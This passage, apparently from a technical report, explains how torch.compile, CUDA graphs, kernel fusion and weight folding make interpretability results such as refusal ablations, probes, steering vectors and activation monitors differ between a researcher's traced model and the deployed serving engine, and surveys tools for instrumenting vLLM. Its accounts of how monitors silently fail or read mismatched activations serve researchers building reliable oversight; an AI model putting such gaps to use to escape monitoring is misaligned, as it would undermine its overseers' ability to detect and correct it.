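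### Hooks that no guard watches

Guards can also miss a change that the researcher makes on purpose. PyTorch hooks attach to modules, the named building blocks of a model. To change m, the researcher attaches a hook to the module that multiplies by D and has it alter the module's input. *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023) documents how the compiler handles such hooks, and the description still applies in PyTorch 2.14. Dynamo traces through any hook in place before compilation and includes its operations in the compiled program. By default, Dynamo puts no guard on a module's collection of hooks, which saves time on every call. But if someone adds, changes or removes a hook after compilation, the compiled program may run as it did before.

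This makes it easy to get a false null result by doing things in a natural order:

1. The researcher compiles the model and runs 500 dangerous prompts as a baseline. The model refuses 480.
2. The researcher attaches a hook that sets one entry of m to zero.
3. The researcher runs the same 500 prompts. The shapes and settings haven't changed, so every guard passes and the runtime reuses the program compiled in step 1, which doesn't contain the hook.
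4. The model again refuses 480, and the researcher concludes that the entry isn't necessary for refusal.

The opposite order fails too. If the researcher compiles the model with the hook in place and then removes the hook to measure the baseline, the compiled program still zeroes the entry, so the "baseline" is a second ablated run.

A partial failure is harder to spot. Suppose that zeroing the entry stops every refusal, and that 100 of the 500 prompts in step 3 arrive in a batch size the compiler hasn't seen. Those prompts fail a guard, so Dynamo records the function again, this time with the hook. The model answers all 100 but still refuses about 384 of the other 400. The researcher would report that the entry accounts for a fifth of refusals, when it accounts for all of them.

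The setting `torch._dynamo.config.skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` is True by default. If the researcher sets it to False before compiling, changing the hooks triggers recompilation, but calls are slower. The researcher can instead call `torch.compiler.reset()` after every change to discard the compiled programs in memory.

Even with the right setting, the experiment should include a positive control, an intervention that is certain to have an effect. The researcher could use the same hook at the same stage of the experiment to set all of m to zero in every layer. Without any contribution from its MLPs, the model will produce different text, so if the text doesn't change, the hook isn't running. The control has to cover every batch size in the experiment to catch partial failures. Comparing the model's next-token scores also helps, rather than only counting refusals. Removing an active entry nearly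 always shifts those scores a little, even when the model still refuses, so scores that match the baseline to the last bit are a warning sign.

### Replay without Python

vLLM compiles at startup, so its program won't contain a hook that someone attaches afterwards, and CUDA graphs add another obstacle, because no Python hook runs during a replay. These recordings of kernel launches are separate from the compiler's graph of tensor operations. Each one stores the kernels' arguments and the memory addresses they use, so new inputs have to go into the same memory that the recorded kernels read.

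Because a recording has a fixed size, the engine pads smaller batches to fit. In an example from *CoRun* (2026), a batch of 31 tokens runs on a graph recorded for 32, with one dummy token added. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) points out that dummy tokens pass through the large matrix multiplications just as real tokens do. In the *CoRun* example, m therefore has 32 rows, and a researcher who averages over all of them will include the dummy token's row by mistake.

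If a Python hook is present during recording, its Python code runs only then, but the GPU work it launches becomes part of the recording. Suppose the hook multiplies an entry of m by a Python number called `strength`, which is 0 during recording. If the researcher later sets `strength` to 1 to restore the baseline, the replayed program still multiplies by 0, because CUDA graphs in PyTorch reuse every kernel argument from the recording. NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors* lists stale numbers like this among the causes of wrong results that produce no error message.

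However, the values stored at a recorded address can change. If `strength` is a tensor that stays in one place in memory, each replay reads its current value. *PreFT* (2026), which applies trained changes to activations inside vLLM, relies on this. Before each pass through the model, ordinary code works out which tokens to change and writes the result into a fixed buffer in every layer. The compiled program then reads the result from that buffer.

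A conditional intervention, such as adding a steering vector only if a probe's score is above a threshold, branches on a computed value. According to NVIDIA's documentation, CUDA graphs don't support such branches outside a special feature aimed at C++ programmers. The usual workaround is to compute a 0 or 1 for each token and multiply the steering vector by it, so the kernel always runs but adds zero for most tokens.

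One conversation can also use different recordings. Engines distinguish prefill, in which the model processes the prompt, from decode, in which it generates the answer one token at a time. vLLM's *CUDA Graphs* explains that, by default, vLLM replays the whole model as one recording when every request in the batch is decoding. For other batches, it replays the model in pieces and runs attention eagerly between them. If no recording fits, it runs without CUDA graphs. vLLM's configuration reference lists up to 51 batch sizes to record by default, from 1 to 512. A probe that reads m at the last token of the prompt and a steering vector applied during the answer may therefore act on different programs, even within one request.

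By default, SGLang no longer uses torch.compile for prefill. It records CUDA graphs directly and stops the recording at functions a developer has marked, which run as ordinary Python every time. On a 120-billion-parameter model, LMSYS measured prefill at 1.70 times the speed of eager execution with this method and 1.45 times with the compiler-based one. SGLang also has a debugging flag, `--debug-cuda-graph`, which runs the model eagerly but keeps the buffers and other preparation that replay uses. If a hook works with the flag and fails without it, the recording is the likely cause.

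### vLLM's modes and what eager execution turns off

vLLM has four compilation modes:

| Mode | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0, NONE | Runs the Python code eagerly |
| 1, STOCK_TORCH_COMPILE | Uses PyTorch's standard compiler |
| 2, DYNAMO_TRACE_ONCE | Captures the model once and removes the guards, so it never recompiles |
| 3, VLLM_COMPILE (default) | Uses vLLM's own compiler, which splits the graph into pieces, adds its own rewrites, and can make versions for particular sizes |

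Researchers often make hooks work by running vLLM with `--enforce-eager`, which turns off torch.compile and CUDA graphs. For some operations, this option also makes vLLM run different code from the deployed program. According to the configuration reference, vLLM by default uses its custom operators when it runs without Inductor, the part of PyTorch's compiler that generates kernels. When Inductor is on, vLLM disables those operators and lets Inductor generate fused kernels instead.

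If a finding holds in eager mode but fails in the default mode, the researcher can narrow down the cause with more specific options from the debugging guide. `-cc.cudagraph_mode=NONE` turns off only the CUDA graphs. `-cc.backend=eager` turns off Inductor but keeps Dynamo's graph capture, so if the finding still fails, the generated kernels probably aren't the cause. `-cc.mode=0` turns off compilation, but the researcher should then check which CUDA graph mode is active, because vLLM needs its compiler to record the model in pieces.

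These tests are also more reliable with the compilation cache turned off. vLLM saves compiled programs on disk and picks one by a key computed from the settings and the model's code. Its developers say this cache is "unfortunately not always correct", usually because the key leaves out something that matters. A researcher who changes the model between runs could then load the program compiled before the change. Setting `VLLM_DISABLE_COMPILE_CACHE=1` prevents this.

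## Operator fusion: internal values that vanish, change or exist twice

A researcher who knows exactly which compiled program served a request may still not find the studied activation in it. Operator fusion can keep an activation out of memory, change its value slightly, or create two copies of it in the program. Interpretability libraries create a similar mismatch when they rewrite a model's weights before analysis.

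### The attention pattern that never reaches memory

Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads. For every token, a head uses three short vectors called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, which gives each of them a score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values. With the vectors for all tokens in matrices Q, K and V, and leaving out a constant scaling factor,

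S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV.

P is the attention pattern. A finding like "this head attends mostly to the subject of the sentence" is a claim about P.

For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, P has about 67 million entries per head. At 16 bits each, the patterns of one layer occupy 4.3 gigabytes, and moving that much data to and from memory is slow. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a kernel that never writes S or P to the GPU's main memory. It loads Q, K and V in small blocks into fast memory on the chip and computes each block's share of the output there. In a test on a GPT-2 model, this cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, although the kernel did 13 percent more arithmetic.

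The difficult part is softmax, because each weight depends on the sum over all the scores and the kernel sees only one block at a time. The solution is to keep a running maximum, a running sum and a running weighted total, and to rescale them whenever a larger score turns up. Take a token with scores 0, 1, 2 and 0 for four tokens whose values are the single numbers 8, 4, 2 and 16. To keep the arithmetic simple, use powers of 2 instead of powers of e. The ordinary calculation gives 1, 2, 4 and 1, which add up to 8, so the weights are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, and the output is 5. A kernel that takes two tokens at a time gets there like this:

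1. The first block has scores 0 and 1, so the maximum is 1. The kernel computes 2^(0−1) = 0.5 and 2^(1−1) = 1. The running sum is 1.5, and the weighted total is 0.5 × 8 + 1 × 4 = 8.
2. The second block has scores 2 and 0, which raises the maximum to 2. The kernel multiplies its earlier results by 2^(1−2) = 0.5, so the sum becomes 0.75 and the total becomes 4.
3. The new terms are 2^(2−2) = 1 and 2^(0−2) = 0.25. The sum is now 2, and the total is 4 + 1 × 2 + 0.25 × 16 = 10.
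4. The output is 10 / 2 = 5.

The result is exact apart from rounding, but the kernel never computes the weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. It computes 0.5 for the first token and discards it before the final sum is known. By contrast, the fused kernel for m computes every entry of m in full.

A researcher can still rebuild the attention pattern P from the queries and keys. Dao and colleagues do this during training, when a later step needs P again. Rebuilding P for a single token takes little compute, because that token's row has only 8,192 entries per head in this example. But the deployed program doesn't use the rebuilt pattern, so changing it has no effect on the output.

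A researcher working on the traced graph might test whether attention to the third token matters by setting that token's weight to zero, which lowers the output from 5 to 4. With a fused kernel, the usual tool is a mask, which adds minus infinity to the token's score before softmax. This also makes the third token's weight zero, but softmax then divides the full weight among the other three tokens as 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which raises the output from 5 to 8. Both experiments could be described as removing attention to the third token, but in this example they move the output in opposite directions.

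Masks are also less precise. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a custom mask in Transformers normally applies to every head in a layer, so it can't block attention to a token in just one head. The FlashAttention-2 option doesn't accept custom masks.

### Asking Transformers for the pattern

The Transformers library offers several attention implementations. The `eager` option stores the full attention pattern. The default is SDPA (scaled dot product attention), a PyTorch function that picks the fastest kernel available for the input.

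Whether the library switches kernels when a researcher requests attention weights depends on the version. Older documentation, in a change titled *[`BERT`] Add support for sdpa*, describes the library printing a warning and then automatically switching to the slower eager code. The current SDPA function prints a warning that recommends the eager option, but it runs without switching and returns no weights.

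Under the older behaviour, requesting attention weights changed the program under study, and at one point it also triggered a bug. *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* corrected the masking in Llama for these runs. Cohere, Gemma, DBRX and OLMo models used the same code. The fix added tests that SDPA and eager outputs match when attention weights are requested.

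The kernel can also change without the researcher requesting it. Some layers of Gemma 4 have heads with 512 numbers per vector, too many for PyTorch's fast kernels in the mode Transformers was using. According to *Fix silent SDPA math-kernel fallback for GQA* (July 2026), PyTorch silently fell back to a kernel that stores all the scores, and long prompts caused out-of-memory errors. An ordinary hook still couldn't have read those scores, because SDPA returns only the finished output.

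Choosing the eager option explicitly is therefore safer when recording attention patterns. The researcher can then switch kernels without reloading the model, by calling `set_attn_implementation("sdpa")`, and check that outputs on the same prompts barely change.

### Which activations vLLM's fusions remove

Fusion affects most of the places where researchers attach hooks, and attention is the extreme case. vLLM's *Fusion torch.compile passes* lists which operations the engine's compiler merges and when. Several fusions involve RMSNorm, the normalization used in Llama and many other recent models. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a trained number called the gain. In this table, "quantization" means conversion to 8 or 4 bits.

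| Operations merged | Value that no longer reaches memory at full precision | Default | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU and multiply, quantization | m | On, with conditions | All |
| Residual add, RMSNorm, quantization | x, the normalized input | On, with conditions | All |
| Sum across GPUs, residual add, RMSNorm | Dm, or attention's contribution to the residual stream | On for recent NVIDIA chips when several GPUs share each layer | Low only |
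| Attention, quantization | The heads' output | Off | All |
| Query and key normalization, position encoding | Normalized queries and keys before position encoding | Off | Low only |
| Position encoding, write to the key-value cache | Position-encoded keys, except in the cache itself | On for some AMD setups | Low only (256 or fewer) |

The fusions with quantization matter only for models with 8-bit or 4-bit activations. In a 16-bit model, m and x still reach memory because the next matrix multiplication reads them. SiLU(Gx) doesn't, because one kernel applies SiLU and does the elementwise multiplication.

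The residual stream remains available at full precision because later layers add to it. A probe or steering vector on the residual stream is therefore easier to carry over to a quantized deployment than a finding about one entry of m. But the fused kernel updates the residual stream in place, so a hook that stores a reference to the tensor instead of a copy may end up with another layer's value.

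Some values exist only under certain loads, such as the sum across GPUs. When two GPUs share the MLP in layer 16, each computes part of Dm, and they then add their parts. For small batches, one kernel adds the parts, updates the residual stream and normalizes the result, so the complete Dm never reaches memory. For large batches, separate kernels do these steps and Dm is available. On recent NVIDIA chips, the limit for using the single kernel with two GPUs is a tensor of 64 megabytes, or about 8,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, where each token takes up 8 kilobytes at 16 bits. A researcher might be able to read the layer's contribution while the engine processes a large batch of long prompts, but not while it generates the answers.

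Subtracting the residual stream before the layer from the residual stream after it doesn't reliably recover Dm. If an entry is 300 and the layer adds 0.7, bfloat16 rounds the sum back to 300, and the subtraction gives 0 instead of 0.7.

vLLM has a switch, `fuse_act_quant`, for the fusion that removes m, but m may be missing even with the switch off because PyTorch's Inductor has merged the same operations. On NVIDIA chips, Inductor produces a faster fused kernel than vLLM's, so vLLM uses its own only when one of the two steps already runs as a custom kernel or when the model is in NVIDIA's 4-bit format. A researcher can check whether m exists by having PyTorch print the generated code (`TORCH_LOGS=output_code`).

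### Fewer roundings, different values

An activation that still exists after fusion can have a different value. When eager execution runs in bfloat16, each operation typically calculates in 32 bits and rounds its result to 16 before writing it to memory. A fused kernel can pass the 32-bit result directly to the next operation.

For example, suppose one entry of SiLU(Gx) is 1.003 and the matching entry of Ux is 200. Eager execution rounds 1.003 to 1 before multiplying, so the corresponding entry of m is 200. A fused kernel multiplies first, gets 200.6 and rounds it to 201.

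In a 2024 post quoted in *Explanation of Automatic Fusion Module Precision Consistency*, Edward Yang, a core PyTorch developer, writes that the compiler may choose different matrix multiplication algorithms and drop "unnecessary downcast/upcasts when fusing half precision compute together".

The PyTorch setting `emulate_precision_casts` restores the dropped roundings. It is off by default, but the developers turn it on for particular models in their tests. *Enable emulate_precision_casts for mobilenetv2_100* describes a 2026 case in which compiled training of an image classifier failed its accuracy check on an AMD chip. The failure occurred only in float16, another 16-bit format, and affected gradients close to zero. Turning on the setting fixed it.

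For interpretability, this setting is most useful for diagnosing why a finding fails in the compiled model. If the finding holds again with the setting on, the skipped roundings are the likely cause. If it still fails, the cause could be another numerical difference, because the setting doesn't restore the matrix multiplication algorithm that eager execution uses.

PyTorch's determinism settings make a program give the same results each time it runs, but they don't make two different programs agree. A user of PyTorch 2.7.1 turned them on and still found that compiled softmax differed from the eager version (*Torch.compile _softmax in MultiheadAttention does not return same value as eager*).

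Turning off kernel generation does not necessarily restore eager results either. In *Inconsistent precision between PyTorch's built-in backends for the same device*, a user multiplies two bfloat16 matrices and asks for a 32-bit result. Eager execution computes the result in 32 bits. A debugging mode called `aot_eager`, which captures the graph but then runs its operations one by one, computes a 16-bit result and converts it to 32 bits, which cannot recover the lost precision. Inductor's graph multiplies and adds in 32 bits but also rounds to 16 before the final conversion. A researcher who uses a mode like `aot_eager` to find out which compiler stage broke a result may therefore introduce a new difference.

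### One value computed in two places

Reading a number from memory can take a GPU longer than calculating it again. When several later operations use the same value, a compiler may therefore recompute it for each of them instead of storing it once. Inductor decides using rough thresholds, currently around four memory reads and 30 operations, so a small change to the model's code can make it compute two copies of a value it previously stored once.

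The two copies should be equal, but they don't have to be. In *FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful*, PyTorch's developers give this example:

```
max_scaled = x * scale
return exp(max_scaled - x * scale)
```

The function subtracts a number from itself, so it should return exp(0) = 1. Eager execution returned 1, but the compiled version returned infinity.

The cause was the fused multiply-add, a processor instruction that computes a × b + c and rounds only once, at the end. The compiled code rounds the first product but fuses the second multiplication with the subtraction, so the second product is never rounded. The difference between the copies is therefore the rounding error of the first product.

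This can produce infinity in 32-bit arithmetic, for example when x is 65,548 and scale is 65,562. The exact product is 4,297,457,976. Numbers of this size are 512 apart in the 32-bit format, so the product rounds up to 4,297,458,176. Eager execution rounds both copies the same way and subtracts them to get 0. The fused multiply-add subtracts the exact product from the rounded one and gets 200, and exp(200) is too large for a 32-bit number.

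Values in a language model are normally far smaller. With a product near 100, the 32-bit rounding error is below 0.000004, and exp turns that into a factor of at most 1.000004. The mismatch becomes serious when one copy has been rounded to bfloat16 and the other hasn't. Near 100, the copies can then differ by 0.25, which exp turns into a factor of 1.28.

The developers' post also describes the same problem in a softmax that the compiler split into two kernels. The first kernel found the maximum and the sum, and the second recomputed the exponentials with a fused multiply-add. The largest score's exponential should be exactly 1, because the score minus itself is 0, but the recomputed score no longer matched the stored maximum.

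The post, which dates from about March 2024 judging by the bug reports it links to, recommended turning the instruction off for most kernels. Inductor now turns it off by default for CPU code. On GPUs, the mismatch in PyTorch 2.7.1 shows that compiled softmax could still differ from eager softmax in 2025, though perhaps for another reason. PyTorch's documentation still doesn't guarantee that the original case can't occur. The company Modular documents the same gap for its own kernels and offers a version that works around it by subtracting the maximum before scaling, so that the largest score is subtracted from an identical number.

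The second copy matters most when a researcher changes a value. Consider a softmax over two scores, 5 and 3, in a compiled program that splits the work as in the developers' example. The researcher changes the first score from 5 to 3 in the first kernel but overlooks the second kernel. The first kernel finds a maximum of 3 and a sum of 2. The second kernel still computes the first score as 5, so the weights are exp(5 − 3) / 2 = 3.69 and exp(3 − 3) / 2 = 0.5. In the traced graph, the same intervention gives 0.5 and 0.5. No intervention on the traced scores could produce the compiled program's weights, which add up to 4.19, because the traced softmax always produces weights that add up to 1. The intervention carries over only if the researcher changes both copies.

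Inductor has a debugging option, `generate_intermediate_hooks`, that calls a hook on intermediate values it can match to nodes in the captured graph. It is off by default and covers only values that the compiled program writes to memory. It wouldn't show that another kernel recomputes one of these values.

### When the interpretability library rewrites the weights

The alteration can also be in the traced graph instead of the deployed program. RMSNorm multiplies each entry by its gain, and a weight matrix then multiplies the result. A library can multiply the gains into the matrix in advance, which is called folding. This changes the value passed from RMSNorm to the matrix, but the output stays the same apart from rounding.

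For example, if two of the 4,096 entries are n = (1, 4) before the gain and the gains are g = (2, 0.5), the original model stores g × n = (2, 2). After folding, the gains are part of the matrix, and the stored value is (1, 4). A probe with weights (1, −1) scores 0 on the original value but −3 on the folded one. To preserve the score, each probe weight has to be multiplied by the matching gain, which here gives (2, −0.5) and a score of 0.

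Interventions need converting too. Setting an entry to zero has the same effect in both versions, but adding the steering vector (1, 1) to the original value corresponds to adding (0.5, 2) to the folded one. Some findings hold in only one version. The two entries are equal in the original, so "the second entry is the more active" is true only after folding. If a gain is 0, the original value is always 0 in that entry, while the folded value still varies with the input. A probe on the folded value could read information that never reaches the rest of the layer.

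For years, the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens folded normalization weights and centered other weights by default when it loaded a model with `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced version 3.0 of the library in April. That version introduced a replacement, TransformerBridge, which keeps Hugging Face's weights as they are. The old function still works but is deprecated. Two papers that report "TransformerLens activations" may therefore use different coordinates.

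Users of the new version can restore the old processing with `enable_compatibility_mode()`. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, some methods, such as the logit lens, need this processing and give wrong attributions with raw weights. The logit lens applies the model's final vocabulary matrix to an earlier layer's residual stream to see which token scores highest at that point. The function changes the weights in place and can't undo the change, so users have to reload the model to compare it with the original.

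The compatibility mode makes other changes as well:

- It subtracts the average from the weights that write to the residual stream. This has no effect on the output of models like GPT-2, whose normalization, LayerNorm, removes the average anyway. RMSNorm doesn't remove it, so TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* specifies that its folding function needs centering turned off for such models.
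- It centers the vocabulary matrix, which shifts all of a token's output scores (logits) by the same amount. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2. The probabilities stay the same, but a monitor with a threshold of 4 on the top score would no longer trigger.
- It moves the biases of the attention values (constants that some models, including GPT-2, add to every value) into the bias of the attention output.

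Moving the value biases preserves the output only while the attention weights add up to 1. When they do, a constant added to every value adds exactly that constant to the output, whatever the attention pattern.

In the earlier four-token example, suppose the values 8, 4, 2 and 16 each include a bias of 2. After the rewrite, the values are 6, 2, 0 and 14, and the program adds 2 at the end, so the output is still 5. Setting the third token's weight to zero lowers the original program's output from 5 to 4. In the rewritten program the third value is 0, so the same change leaves the output at 5. A researcher making this change would therefore see attention to the third token affect the output only in the original program. The two programs agree on every unmodified run. They also agree when the researcher masks the token instead, because softmax then makes the remaining weights add up to 1 again.

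## Reading and changing activations inside a serving engine

A researcher could avoid comparing two programs by measuring activations in the deployed program itself, which several tools now make possible in vLLM. But reading a value requires extra code, and the compiler may produce different kernels to accommodate it. The measured program would then be close to the deployed one but not identical.

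### How a hook changes what the compiler builds

A hook that only reads an activation can change the model's output. To read m in the fused kernel that computes it and converts it to 8 bits, the researcher inserts a copying operation between the two steps. This operation is opaque to the compiler, so the compiled code has to finish computing m and write it to memory before the copy can start, which undoes the fusion. The conversion then starts from an m rounded to 16 bits, while the fused kernel may have used the 32-bit value directly.

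The effect depends on where the hook is. A 16-bit model writes m to memory even without a hook, so hooking m adds little overhead beyond the copy.

Changing a value doesn't require storing it. If the researcher writes the edit as ordinary tensor arithmetic, such as multiplying m by a row of ones with a single zero, the compiler can merge the multiplication into the kernel that computes m. *PreFT* uses this approach because a custom operator forced the compiler to split the graph, which added more time than the operator saved. Because the compiler treats the edit as part of the program, every later operation that uses m must receive the edited value, even if the compiler computes m twice.

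PyTorch's *Printing and Inspecting Tensors Inside torch.compile*, from 2026, describes several ways to inspect values without a graph break. One operator prints a tensor during the forward pass. The `@leaf_function` decorator lets compiled code call any Python function, for instance to write an activation's size to a file. Other tools log gradients or print the activations of every module. But avoiding a graph break doesn't guarantee that the kernels stay the same. A leaf function is opaque to the compiler, so the compiler has to store any value it passes to one. PyTorch's examples use `aot_eager`, the debugging mode that runs captured operations one by one, so they don't show how the tools affect fused kernels.

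### DMI-Lib: copying activations from the compiled graph

DMI-Lib, which researchers at the University of Maryland released in May 2026, puts its hooks inside the compiled program. Each hook, called a HookPoint, looks like an ordinary PyTorch module that returns its input unchanged. When the computation reaches it, a custom operator launches a GPU kernel that copies the activation into a reserved area of GPU memory. A separate CPU thread then moves the copies out while the model keeps running. Because a GPU kernel makes the copy instead of a Python callback, a CUDA graph can record and replay it. DMI-Lib can read activations but not change them.

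Its developers tested how each hook affects the output of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, in vLLM. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* reports these results:

| Hook point | Output in bfloat16 | Output in 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | Identical | Identical |
| Residual stream and normalized inputs | Identical | Identical |
| Queries and keys | Changed | Identical |
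| Values, heads' output, attention's output | Identical | Identical |
| Attention scores and pattern | Inaccessible | Inaccessible |
| MLP input, inner activation and output | Identical | Identical |
| Final normalization and output scores | Identical | Identical |

"Identical" here means equal to the last bit. Outputs that match this closely are good evidence that the activations match too, because a changed activation in a middle layer usually alters at least the last digits of some output score.

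The developers attribute the change from the query and key hooks to disrupted fusion. Qwen3 normalizes each query and key, then encodes the token's position by rotating pairs of entries, and a hook between those steps would force an extra rounding. Suppose a normalized pair is (1.003, 1), and the rotation calculates one entry of the result as 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second. A fused kernel gets 0.8 × 1.003 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2024. With the hook, bfloat16 first rounds 1.003 to 1, and the result is 0.2. The rounding changes the first number by 0.3 percent, but the result by about 1.2 percent. In the 32-bit model, the storage format is as precise as the arithmetic, so storing the pair loses nothing. The attention values are neither normalized nor rotated, which may be why hooks on them had no effect.

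This is encouraging for probes on the residual stream, but the test covers only one small, unquantized model. In an 8-bit model, a hook on m would break up a fusion that the 16-bit model doesn't have, so the "identical" result in the MLP row may not hold.

Collecting activations slows the engine only slightly as long as the researcher doesn't collect too many. In offline tests with Hugging Face Transformers, seven hooks per layer slowed generation by 0.4 to 6.8 percent, compared with 34 to 60 percent for ordinary PyTorch hooks. With live requests in vLLM, the average overhead was about 6 percent. In a test that only processed prompts, turning on all 325 hooks, including those for attention patterns, raised the overhead to between 575 and 726 percent because the connection between GPU and CPU couldn't carry the data fast enough.

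DMI-Lib can avoid most of this slowdown by discarding the activations of some requests, which cut the overhead from 692 to 56 percent in one test. One of its built-in rules discards activations from the newest requests in the batch. A researcher who uses this rule collects fewer activations from requests that arrive while the system is busy, and those requests may run in larger batches with different kernels.

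Attention patterns remain the main gap. To demonstrate DMI-Lib, its developers looked for known types of attention head in Qwen3-0.6B. They found one head that attends from a repeated name to its first occurrence and another that attends almost entirely to the first word. But to read the attention weights, they had to switch the model from FlashAttention to eager attention. These heads probably behave similarly under FlashAttention because the mathematics is the same, but the demonstration didn't test that.

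### Tools that also steer

vLLM-Lens, a plugin from the UK AI Security Institute, covers fewer places but can both read and steer the residual stream. Its developers built it partly because some behaviors appear only in very large models. It can spread a model over several machines, and they used it to run three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes.

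In a speed test, the 30-billion-parameter model OPT-30B generated 1,000 answers while one layer's residual stream was saved for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, but about 20 percent slower than vLLM when no activations were read. vLLM-Lens had been tuned on the same cluster, which may favor it. The plugin relies on PyTorch hooks, so the model presumably has to run in eager mode while the plugin is in use.

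In the same test, vLLM-Lens was 10.6 times as fast as the vLLM version of nnsight then available, although a development version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens's speed on one GPU. nnsight is more flexible. *NNsight and NDIF* explains that it turns a researcher's experiment into an "intervention graph" separate from the program running the model. The experiment can read or replace the inputs and outputs of many parts of the model.

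*vLLM Hook v1*, a plugin from IBM released in November 2026, keeps CUDA graphs on by default. It can capture hidden states, queries and keys, and it can also steer hidden states. An analysis step can then recompute attention patterns from the saved queries and keys. Documentation for an earlier version, IBM's *vLLM.hook*, describes its captured hidden states as numerically equivalent to those from vLLM's own extraction feature. That comparison doesn't show whether either capture method changes the model's output.

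*ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a system, OrigaMI, that compiles "apps" such as probes and steering vectors into vLLM's CUDA graphs. For apps that need attention weights, OrigaMI replaces FlashAttention with a modified kernel called FlashInspect, which reports every weight above a chosen threshold.

A token's provisional weight, calculated from the scores seen so far, can only fall, because the running sum only grows. FlashInspect therefore keeps every token whose provisional weight reaches the threshold and later removes those whose final weight is below it.

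In the earlier example, the scores are 0, 1, 2 and 0, the weights use powers of 2, and the threshold is 0.2. The kernel keeps both tokens in the first block because their provisional weights are 0.33 and 0.67. In the second block, the weights are 0.5 and 0.125, so it keeps only the token with score 2. By then the first token's weight has fallen to 0.125, so the final list contains only the two tokens with weights 0.25 and 0.5. Since the weights add up to 1, at most five tokens can reach 0.2, which keeps the list short even for long prompts. In a test with prompts of about 16,000 tokens, FlashInspect increased the time per generated token by 4.9 percent, compared with 22.7 percent for recomputing the weights.

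A researcher can therefore read the largest attention weights from the kernel that produces the answer, but still can't edit them. OrigaMI lists the MLP's input and output among the places it exposes, but not m, so the experiment that sets one entry of m to zero would need a new hook point.

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, read and steer activations in models that DeepSpeed, another inference library, splits across several GPUs. They wrap selected layers to record the outputs of attention, the MLP and the whole layer. Their reported results need to be read with care because one table lists steering effects at layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers, and another table's caption still contains a reminder to replace dummy values.

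| Tool | How the model runs | What it exposes | Can it change values? | Comparison with unhooked outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | Compiled, with CUDA graphs | Most activations, but not attention patterns under FlashAttention | No | Bit by bit, for each hook point |
| vLLM-Lens | With PyTorch hooks, presumably eagerly | Residual stream | Yes | None reported |
| vLLM Hook, version 1 | With CUDA graphs by default | Hidden states, queries and keys | Yes, hidden states | None reported |
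| nnsight's vLLM version | Eagerly, according to Blum and colleagues | Inputs and outputs of many modules | Yes | None reported |
| OrigaMI | With CUDA graphs | Inputs and outputs of attention and the MLP, queries, keys, values, large attention weights | Yes, except attention weights | Identical tokens when no app steers |
| Desai, Huang and Zhu's system | In DeepSpeed, with wrapped layers | Outputs of attention, the MLP and the layer | Yes | None reported |

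OrigaMI's comparison is weaker than DMI-Lib's because small changes in the output scores usually don't change the chosen token. A researcher can run the missing test for the other tools by comparing output scores for the same prompts, at the same batch size, with and without a read-only hook.

The type of edit can also change how the model runs. EasySteer, another vLLM add-on, keeps a simple steering vector inside the CUDA graph. For more complex edits, it runs Python between recorded pieces of the model, which Blum and colleagues found could reduce throughput by up to 39 percent. An experiment that compares a simple edit with a complex one may therefore also be comparing two different programs.

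### Reading the right tensor

Even in the right program, it is easy to read the wrong variable. In Transformers, a Llama layer adds the MLP's output to the residual stream and returns the sum. In vLLM, the layer returns the MLP's output and the residual stream as two separate tensors, and the next layer adds and normalizes them in one fused kernel. If an entry of the residual stream is 300 and the MLP adds 4, a hook that saves the first tensor gets 4 instead of 304.

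*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a library for running probes on live traffic, adds the two tensors before the fused kernel overwrites them. It stops with an error if a layer returns unrecognized output. *VERS* (2026) also uses the sum, editing it to steer a model inside vLLM.

A steering experiment may not reveal this mistake. Adding a vector to either tensor changes the sum by the same amount, apart from rounding, so steering works even if the researcher has picked the wrong one. A probe at the same place would fail, and setting an entry to zero would fail too, because zeroing the 4 still leaves 300 in the residual stream.

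### Monitors that read a second copy

Some monitors leave the deployed program unchanged. After it answers the user, they feed the text into a second model and read that model's activations. *AERIC* (2026) uses the term "same-pass" for the opposite design, in which a monitor may use only values the answering model has already computed.

A probe can run on a second model instead of the deployed one when it only needs to detect something in the text. Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with the Japanese company Rakuten on probes that detect personal information. The probes read activations from a separate "sidecar" model and scored 96 percent, compared with 51 percent when the same model judged the text directly. Whether a message contains someone's phone number doesn't depend on which model wrote it, so the sidecar doesn't need to be equivalent to the deployed model.

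Questions about the model that wrote the text, such as whether it represented its own answer as false, are different. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) fed conversations from two small models into a 32-billion-parameter model and found that probes on the large model gave less consistent results for those conversations than for its own. But the models that wrote the conversations had different weights from the model that read them, so we can't infer from this how well an exact second copy would do.

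When the weights are the same, the remaining differences come from how the two programs run. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) studies monitors that continue from the answering model's stored keys and values. But the researchers rebuild those keys and values by running the recorded text through the model again. To make the second run match the first, they keep the batch size at 1 and use the same software versions and numerical precision.

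A busy serving engine can't control batch size this way. It also generates an answer one token at a time, while a second copy of the model can process the finished answer all at once, often with different kernels. The copy therefore processes the right text but may compute slightly different activations. The differences can be larger if the copy runs in 16 bits and the deployed model in 8. Using a copy also requires an extra forward pass for every conversation, and an intervention on the copy only shows how the copy would respond.

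### Leaving the instruments in place

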